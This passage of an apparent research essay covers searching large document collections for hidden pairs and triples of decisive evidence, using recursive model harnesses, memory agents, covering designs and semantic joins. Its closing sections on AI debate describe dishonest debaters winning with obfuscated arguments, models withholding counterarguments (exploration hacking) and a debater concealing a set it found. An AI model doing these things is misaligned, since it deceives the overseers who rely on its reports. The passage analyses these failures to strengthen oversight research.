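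Zhang, Kraska and Khattab describe the work in OOLONG-Pairs as growing with the square of the input, because the answer involves nearly all pairs. The number of readings can grow more slowly, because readers can label each question once and the program can then select the users who meet the condition and list the pairs. The task is no harder than a lookup by Singhal and colleagues' measure, which counts model calls, not program steps.

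In this approach, readers describe every item instead of choosing which ones look suspicious, as they do in promotion. Promotion would probably lose the earlier pair of the manager's leave record for 3 March and the invoice with her signature from that day. If readers instead write down the people, dates and actions in each of the 10,000 records, a program can find the conflict after one round of 100 readings. Random reshuffling would take 10,100 readings on average.

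The searcher has to know in advance what to describe, and few people would have thought to describe the noise in Schön's graphs. The labels must also be right for every member of the set. If readers get 95% of labels right, both labels in a pair are correct about 90% of the time, and all three in a triple about 86% of the time. Success rates multiply the same way for promotion, but a reader can usually record a date more reliably than judge whether a harmless-looking record will matter.

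Later work improved the labelling and the code. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, gave each model call its own files and tools. On a version of OOLONG with texts of up to four million tokens, GPT-5 scored 59% when it read the whole text, 64% as a recursive language model and 81% in their system. These tasks require a model to label items and calculate totals, but not to find pairs.

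More levels of calls do not always help. With Qwen3-Coder, the OOLONG-Pairs score fell from 23.1 with one level to 21.1 with three, because the model often wrote faulty code and each extra level gave it more chances to do so. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeats the OOLONG experiments, also reports a trade-off from adding a second level.

Merging the results can still lose information. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a model trained to split up long texts. On OOLONG tasks, it did worse than GPT-5.4 on shorter texts but caught up on those over 40,000 tokens. In another test, which asked for the most common words in a text, it chose a way of merging that discarded some of the counts. Its accuracy fell as filler made those words a smaller share of the text.

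In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models to divide up tasks this way. After training on OOLONG-Pairs inputs of 8,000 tokens, a recursive model did about as well on inputs of 32,000, while an ordinary model improved mainly at the length it was trained on. The recursive model could run the same program on more pieces.

The researchers also tested five tasks from CTC-Bench at lengths from 32,000 to one million tokens, including a search for contradictions in a million tokens of text. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 7.9 out of 100 when it read the text directly and 19.1 as a recursive model. A version trained to divide up tasks reached 39.8, but the researchers had designed its training material around the types of task in the test. Its score therefore shows what is possible when the designer knows which kind of combination to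 expect.

### Reading in sequence with limited memory

A system can have one reader go through a text in order and keep notes, instead of dividing the text among many readers. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the model reads each chunk together with its current notes, then replaces those notes with new ones of limited length. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

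The weakness is that the reader has to judge each chunk before seeing what follows. Shi and colleagues call the result "premature pruning of latent evidence". In the chain of three company records, a reader who sees the business register page before the payment has no reason to write down the firm's owner. If the records come in random order and the reader notes only what already looks relevant, a single pass has a one-in-six chance of finding the whole chain, because the payment must come before the register page and the register page before the staff file. Copying leads into every cluster avoids the problem because every remaining record is checked again after each discovery.

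Shi and colleagues' system, ReMemR1, lets the model go back to its earlier notes. After each chunk, the model writes new notes and a short query. The system finds the old set of notes that contains the largest share of the query's words and shows it to the model with the next chunk. This added less than 0.2% to the running time.

ReMemR1 outperformed MemAgent, an existing system that keeps only its latest notes, on questions that depended on facts from more than one document. With 6,400 documents and a 7-billion-parameter model, ReMemR1 answered 80.8% of HotpotQA questions correctly and MemAgent 75.8%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a question set not used in training, the figures were 50.3% and 44.7%. MemAgent's HotpotQA score was still good, only six points below the 81.8% it had reached with 50 documents. Having the question from the start probably helps it select what to keep, an advantage that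 an overseer looking for an unknown problem does not have.

ReMemR1 can reread old notes but not the original text, so it can recover a fact that later notes replaced but not one the reader never wrote down. The system in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) avoids this loss by storing every step of an agent's work word for word. It chooses which parts to show only once it has a question, because a result that seems incidental may determine an answer many steps later.

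Summaries and originals can also work together. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) describes a system that gives every search result and web page an identifying number. Its summaries keep the number beside each fact, so a later agent can reopen the full source. In a cluster search, numbered notes would let the searcher carry hundreds of leads in little space and reopen one when a possible partner appears. The originals are of limited use if the summary leaves out a fact, because the agent then has no number with which to find its source.

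### Choosing passages as a set

Once a system has stored the evidence, it must choose what to show a reader, usually by scoring each passage against the question and taking the highest-ranked ones. In Xu and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-70B, this method raised accuracy on the lookup task from 15% to about 80%, because a single passage contained the answer. On the script task, where the evidence was scattered, it lowered accuracy from 18% to between 10% and 14%.

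Ranking passages one by one also ignores what the reader already has. Suppose there is room for two records and the question is whether the invoice of 3 March is genuine. If the collection contains two copies of the invoice, both may rank above the leave record, so the reader would see the same document twice. A system that chooses the records as a set can take one copy and then look for a record that adds new information.

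*Recall What Is Missing* (2026) treats this as a problem of choosing a limited number of memories to use together. Its system chooses from a list of candidates supplied by an ordinary memory system, so it cannot select a record missing from that list. *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (2026) describes a method that builds the set step by step, balancing each memory's relevance to the question against how much it adds to the coverage of those already chosen. The method also records which groups of memories are close in meaning and uses those links to avoid picking near-duplicates.

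Avoiding near-duplicates could be a mistake in a search for suspicious combinations. A system designed for variety might have shown a reader only one of Schön's first two papers, because they were so similar. To catch copied data, the searcher would instead need to put similar items in the same cluster.

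## Keeping coverage of combinations that leave no trace

A searcher who worries about hidden sets can keep bringing unflagged items together, but this takes thousands of readings for a pair and about a million for a triple. Other methods take much less work, but they require knowing what kind of detail connects the items, or which items they are, and the reading model doesn't include that information.

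### Splitting the budget

The simplest safeguard is to run two searches side by side. The searcher spends a share ρ of the readings on randomly reshuffling all the items and the rest on promotion, and stops when either search succeeds.

Suppose random reshuffling alone would find the set after R readings. With only a share ρ of the readings, it now finds the set after R/ρ readings in total. Similarly, a set that promotion alone would find after A readings now takes A/(1 − ρ). When ρ is one half, finding any set takes at most twice as many readings as the better method would need alone, and the searcher doesn't need to know in advance which method is better. If copying leads is added as a third method and each method gets a third of the readings, the factor is 3.

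The table uses the running example with a false-flag rate of 5%. The figures for visible sets assume that every member reached the pool.

| Share for reshuffling (ρ) | Hidden pair | Visible pair | Hidden triple | Visible triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101,000 | 139 | 10.3 million | 256 |
| 50% | 20,200 | 250 | 2.1 million | 460 |
| 90% | 11,200 | 1,250 | 1.1 million | 2,300 |

An even split has the best worst-case factor, but it may not have the lowest average cost. Promotion needs so few readings that multiplying them by ten does little harm, while doubling the cost of a hidden pair adds 10,100. If w is the chance that the set is hidden, the average of the two costs is lowest when

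(ρ/(1 − ρ))² = wR / ((1 − w)A)

If a pair is as likely to be hidden as visible, this gives reshuffling 90% of the readings. If only one decisive pair in a hundred is hidden, it gives reshuffling 47%, so an even split is about right.

A searcher who restarts promotion after each failure already splits the budget between reshuffling and promotion. In the running example, each attempt takes 170 readings, and the first 100 are a random round over the whole collection. Reshuffling therefore gets 59% of the readings, and finding a hidden pair takes about 17,200 readings on average. This holds even if readers flag the same items every time, as long as the searcher regroups all the items at random at each restart.

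Splitting the readings between carrying suspicious items forward and reshuffling protects only the combinations that the searcher has enough readings to find by reshuffling. If 20,000 readings are divided equally, a hidden pair has a 63% chance of sharing a cluster during the reshuffling, and a hidden triple has about a 1% chance.

### Planning every pair in advance

A covering design, the planned list of clusters mentioned earlier, avoids most of the repeated pairings that random reshuffling produces. The most efficient kind is an *affine plane*, which puts every pair of items in the same cluster exactly once.

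Nine items in clusters of three are enough to show how it works. Write the items in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

The clusters are the rows, the columns and the two sets of diagonals. A diagonal that runs off one side of the square continues from the opposite side.

| Round | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Rows | 1 2 3, 4 5 6, 7 8 9 |
| Columns | 1 4 7, 2 5 8, 3 6 9 |
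| Falling diagonals | 1 5 9, 2 6 7, 3 4 8 |
| Rising diagonals | 1 6 8, 2 4 9, 3 5 7 |

Each round groups every item with two others, so after four rounds it has been paired with all eight. The plan takes 12 readings, and each covers three of the 36 pairs, so fewer readings could not cover every pair.

The same construction works for any prime number. With a capacity of 101, the searcher arranges 10,201 items in a square of 101 columns and 101 rows, numbered from 0 to 100. In round s, the item in column x and row y goes into cluster y − sx, with all arithmetic wrapping round from 100 to 0. The rounds run from s = 0 to s = 100, and one last round uses the columns as clusters. Two items in different columns share a cluster when s times the difference between their columns equals the difference between their rows. Because 101 is prime, exactly one s satisfies this. Two items in the same column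 share a cluster only in the last round. Every pair therefore shares a cluster exactly once in 102 rounds, which take 10,302 readings.

The running example also fits, even though its clusters hold only 100 items. If the searcher leaves one row and one column of the square empty, exactly 10,000 places remain. Every cluster crosses the empty row or the empty column, so none has more than 100 items. Two clusters are empty, which reduces the plan to 10,300 readings, close to the minimum of 10,100.

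Random reshuffling takes far longer to be this thorough. After 102 rounds, 36% of pairs have still not been read together. With 49,995,000 pairs in all, the searcher needs about 1,780 rounds, or 178,000 readings, to expect fewer than one to be left. The plan saves far fewer readings when the search stops on finding one particular pair. It then takes about 5,150 readings on average, half as many as random reshuffling and close to the lower bound derived earlier.

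A plan has weaknesses that random reshuffling does not. Someone who knew the plan could hide a pair in the last clusters, so the searcher should assign items to places at random. New evidence that arrives halfway through misses the earlier rounds. Each pair also has only one chance to be recognised, so if readers recognise a pair 90% of the time, one pass misses a tenth of the pairs. A second pass with different readers and a new arrangement would raise the success rate to 99% if the readers' misses are independent. The two passes take 20,600 readings, while random reshuffling needs about 51,500 for the same success rate.

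Planning does not make it practical to cover every triple, because any complete plan needs at least 1.03 million readings. Some designs come very close to this minimum. One of them, an *inversive plane*, covers every triple among 10,202 items exactly once with 1,030,402 clusters of 102, but this is still a hundred times as many readings as covering every pair requires. The plan for pairs brings only about 1% of triples together.

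### Asking a model for every matching pair

Database researchers face the same problem when they match the rows of two tables according to a condition written in ordinary language, an operation they call a *semantic join*. Trummer (2025), in *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently*, gives the example of prosecutors who want to find every email that contradicts a statement by a company's executives. The obvious method is to ask a language model about each pair of email and statement separately. At GPT-4's prices, comparing two lists of 10,000 short texts this way would have cost about $600,000.

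Trummer's alternative is a *block nested loops join*. The program divides each table into batches, puts one batch from each table into one prompt, and asks the model to list all matching pairs by number. It repeats this for every combination of batches. If the tables have r₁ and r₂ rows and the batches have b₁ and b₂ rows, the number of calls falls from r₁ × r₂ to (r₁/b₁) × (r₂/b₂).

This also gives a simple covering design for a single collection. The searcher divides the 10,000 items into 200 half-clusters of 50 and reads every two of them together, which takes 19,900 readings. That is nearly twice as many as the affine plane needs, because the items within each half-cluster are read together 199 times. But the method needs no prime numbers, and the searcher can add a new half-cluster by reading it with each of the existing ones.

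The batches have to leave room for the model's answer. If a row takes s₁ tokens in one table and s₂ in the other, each reported pair takes s₃, and a share σ of pairs match, a call must satisfy

b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₁b₂σs₃ ≤ t

where t is the number of tokens available. Trummer proves that using all the available room costs least and gives a formula for the best batch sizes. When matches are very rare, as they are in a search for a decisive pair, the answer takes almost no room and each table should get half the prompt.

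Nobody knows σ in advance, so Trummer's *adaptive join* starts with a low estimate and large batches. The model must write "Finished" after its last pair. If that word is missing, the answer was cut off, so the program raises the estimate and starts again with smaller batches. In a simulated join of 10,000 rows with 5,000 rows, this cost less than $1,000, compared with over $100,000 for asking about each pair separately.

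Larger batches did not always make the model less accurate. In a test with 100 emails and 10 statements, GPT-4's F1 score for finding contradictions was almost twice as high with batches as with single pairs, and it finished in 3 seconds instead of 435. In two other tests, it did slightly worse with batches. The emails followed a fixed pattern about when someone first heard of some losses, so these contradictions were much easier to spot than most.

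The same test tried a popular shortcut, which is to match each text to its nearest neighbour using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that let a program quickly find texts with similar meanings. This paired advertisements with searches for the same goods perfectly, but it found none of the contradictions. Two contradictory statements need not be each other's closest match, so a searcher who compares only similar items may never compare them.

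A model can also choose the batch sizes by judging how hard the comparison is. *SEMA-SQL* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows a model three rows from each table and has it choose how many rows to compare at once. To match seven nationalities with 32 countries, the model chose batches of ten, and the join took five calls instead of 224. Across ten joins with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system made 93.3% fewer calls and got every answer right. But for matches that needed careful reasoning, such as deciding which post a comment belonged to, the model chose small batches or compared rows one at a time, so a search for subtle combinations would probably reduce calls by much less than 93%.

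Large joins remain expensive with newer models. *Uber-Join* (Guan, Ge and He, 2026) tested ten pairs of tables in which at least one table had 250,000 rows. It estimated that a block join with GPT-5.4, using batches of 100 rows from each table, would cost an average of $97,310 per pair of tables. The join would also score only 0.355 on *gated recall*, which is the share of true matches found, set to zero for any result in which more than a tenth of the reported matches are wrong.

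The estimate is about three cents per call. At that price, covering every pair among 10,000 records of about a line each would cost a few hundred dollars, and covering every triple about $30,000. Longer documents would cost more, and the low score suggests that a model can miss a match even when it is given both members of the pair.

### Extracting features and matching them by computer

Guan and colleagues avoid most of this cost by having the model write programs. Their system, Uber-Join, shows a language model a sample of rows and asks it for a program, such as one that rewrites addresses from one table in the format of the other. The program then runs on every row without calling the model again. To check the program's proposed matches, the model judges up to 100 of them at a time, and the system accepts the whole batch only if the combined result is very likely to stay at least 90% correct.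 The model can also compare some of the remaining rows directly. Guan and colleagues report a gated recall of 0.922 with a budget of $1 per pair of tables.

The guarantee limits how many of the reported matches are wrong but not how many true matches are missing, and the missing ones matter more to somebody looking for a single hidden pair. The tables also contained thousands of matches, so a rule that worked on a sample was likely to work on many other rows.

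A program can do the same for documents if readers first turn each one into a set of fields. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Featurized-Decomposition Join*, developed their method partly for journalists and public defenders who need to match police and court records of the same incident. It works in four steps:

1. A language model judges a sample of pairs, then proposes features that might separate matches from non-matches, such as the date, the place and the officers' names. It adds features for the matches that the first ones handle worst.
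2. The system combines the features into a rule and uses more judged pairs to set the thresholds. For example, two records might be a possible match if their dates are within two days of each other, which allows for small errors, and the places and names are similar enough.
3. The system extracts the features from each record separately, using a model or ordinary code, and a program applies the rule to every pair.
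4. The language model reads the pairs that pass and discards the false matches.

The table shows each method's cost as a percentage of the cost of asking the model about every pair. The target for each method was to find at least 90% of the matches. BARGAIN, one of the cascades described earlier, uses embeddings to select the pairs the model needs to read.

| Task | BARGAIN | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|
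| Films and their actors | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Legal arguments that cite each other | 28.0% | 6.8% |
| Products and their categories | 27.6% | 23.0% |
| Listings of the same product | 36.2% | 25.0% |
| Police records of the same incident | 81.3% | 44.7% |
| Patient notes and medical reactions | 73.9% | 73.8% |

Feature matching saves the most money when one recorded detail is almost enough to identify a match. An actor's name and a film's title do this, but no short list of fields shows which medical reaction a patient's notes describe. To save money, Zeighami and colleagues used the known answers instead of the language model's judgements and calculated what the calls would have cost. The results therefore compare costs but do not test whether a model would have recognised the matches.

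Like the cascades, the method needs examples, so it is hard to apply when there is only one decisive pair. In these tests it sampled pairs until it had 250 matches, which is manageable for the police records because about 1.3% of pairs match. To find a single hidden pair, the searcher must take the features from past cases, made-up pairs, or a guess about what could connect two items.

A guess is often good enough if the searcher uses the features only to choose clusters. Suppose the 10,000 records are spread evenly over the days of a year. About 27 records share each date, so a cluster of 100 can hold three dates, and one round of about 122 readings puts all the records with the same date together. A second round can group them by person and a third by place. With 20 such fields, the search takes roughly 2,500 readings, including the first round to extract them. Every pair that shares at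 least one value ends up in the same cluster at some point, where readers see the original records. The searcher only has to guess that the two records have something in common, without guessing how they fit together. Some values, such as the name of a large supplier, will appear in too many records for one cluster, and those records need a separate plan.

The invoice with the manager's signature and the record of her leave share both a date and a name, so this search would find them twice. It would also find a pair that is parity-like to a reader, as long as the two items share a field. It would probably pair Schön's graphs only if the papers shared some unusual detail other than the noise. Shared values also have to be written the same way. Lin and colleagues give the example of a sales table that lists "IBM" and a customer table that lists "International Business Machines", which a program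 would treat as two companies.

Coincidences become a problem with triples. A program can check all 167 billion of them for three payments that add up to a given total, which no reader could do. But if the amounts are whole numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99, and the sum wraps round as in the secret-sharing example, about 1.7 billion triples will have the right total by chance. A program can pick out the real one only if the values are long enough to make coincidences rare.

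### Naming the set in a debate

All the methods so far assume that nobody knows where the decisive set is. If somebody does and names its items, a reader can check the claim in one reading, whether the set is a pair or a triple, because the check covers only those items and doesn't have to rule out every other possible set, as a search does.

Debate gives an AI system an incentive to name the items, because the debater that convinces the judge receives a reward. A debater that can identify the leave record and the invoice can win by naming them, without the judge having to search. It might be able to identify them because it can take in far more text than the judge, has already searched, or is a copy of the model that forged the signature.

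The opponent can reply by naming further items. A third record might show that the manager came in for one morning during her leave, or that she had authorised her assistant to sign for her. The judge adds that record to the cluster and reads all three together. The first debater may then name a fourth, showing that the authorisation had expired. Each reply adds an item or two, so dozens of replies fit into a cluster of 100. Random reshuffling can't test a set of records this way, because it stops at the first set that looks decisive and may never bring in the record that explains it away.

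The judge still needs protection against a debater who fills the cluster with irrelevant items, because the judge might confirm several true but unimportant facts and give that side too much credit for them. It would help to limit how many items each side may name and to require each side to say what every item is supposed to show. Also, an innocent explanation helps only if the opponent knows where to find it.

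If neither debater knows the set, debate only moves the work of finding it from the judge to the debaters, who face the same lower bound if they have the same reading capacity as everyone else. Their failure to present a set is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a judge starts with a 50% chance that the collection contains a decisive pair. If a debater reshuffles the collection for 5,000 readings and finds nothing, the judge should still put that chance at about 38%.

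A dishonest debater can exploit this. UK AISI describes *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. In many forms of debate, a debater who can't point out the flaw loses, so the flawed argument wins. A contradiction between two steps in a 10,000-step argument could be such a flaw if each step looks sound by itself.

UK AISI's proposal relies on a newer form called *prover-estimator debate*. The prover breaks its case into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each claim a probability without having to find the flaw. UK AISI believes this avoids the problem, but only if small changes in the probabilities do not greatly change the answer.

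That condition fails when the answer is the parity of many uncertain claims. If there are 100 independent claims and the estimator assigns 99% probability to its judgment of each, it can assign only 57% to the answer. With three claims it can assign 97%, so the condition may hold for small hidden sets like those in the running example.

Debaters may also know the set and choose not to name it. UK AISI calls the general problem *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training will not reinforce them. A model could avoid making a counterargument that it doesn't want humans to learn about. UK AISI says nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. One of its ideas is to train one debater further while keeping the other fixed, and see whether the fixed one starts to lose. An overseer could also plant decisive pairs, tell a debater where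 they are, and count how often it names them. Passing that test would show that the debater can name a pair, but it might still keep quiet about one it found itself.

### Testing protocols on synthetic claims

Measuring how well debate handles hidden sets is hard because nobody knows how many a large body of real evidence contains. One proposal is to test oversight protocols on synthetic graphs of claims. A computer generates a random network. Each point stands for a claim, and the links record how a judge would think the claims bear on one another. The claims have no content, so the network can be far larger than any argument a human could check, and the designer still knows the right answer.

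In the proposed version of debate, one claim is the question and each debater argues for one answer. They take turns revealing claims, and the judge calculates how likely each answer is from the claims revealed so far. The designer then compares the judge's probabilities with those the judge would have reached after seeing the whole network. If they are close once the debaters have learned to play well, the protocol works for networks of that kind. The debaters need no language, so they can be tiny neural networks that train in minutes, and a program can try thousands of variations on the rules.

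The researchers have tried the approach on a simplified model of mathematicians who prove theorems together. They searched through about 4,000 ways of rewarding the participants and found one that worked better than those they had designed by hand. They have not yet tested the debate version, or checked whether it ranks protocols in the same order as debates between real language models.

Such a test could measure how often debaters reveal a hidden set, since the designer can plant as many as needed. But the design of the network determines whether hidden sets can occur. If every link joins only two claims, the answer cannot depend directly on the exclusive-or of two other claims, because that needs a link joining all three. A protocol could then do well simply because the network contained none of the hardest combinations to find.

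The results also depend on how common the designer makes these combinations. Real arguments are a poor guide to how common they should be, because people mostly write down the connections they noticed and thought worth recording. The researchers suggest asking language models to list many relevant statements and how they are connected, including the unimportant ones. That would produce a fuller network, but a model could still leave out a connection that appears only when it considers three statements together.
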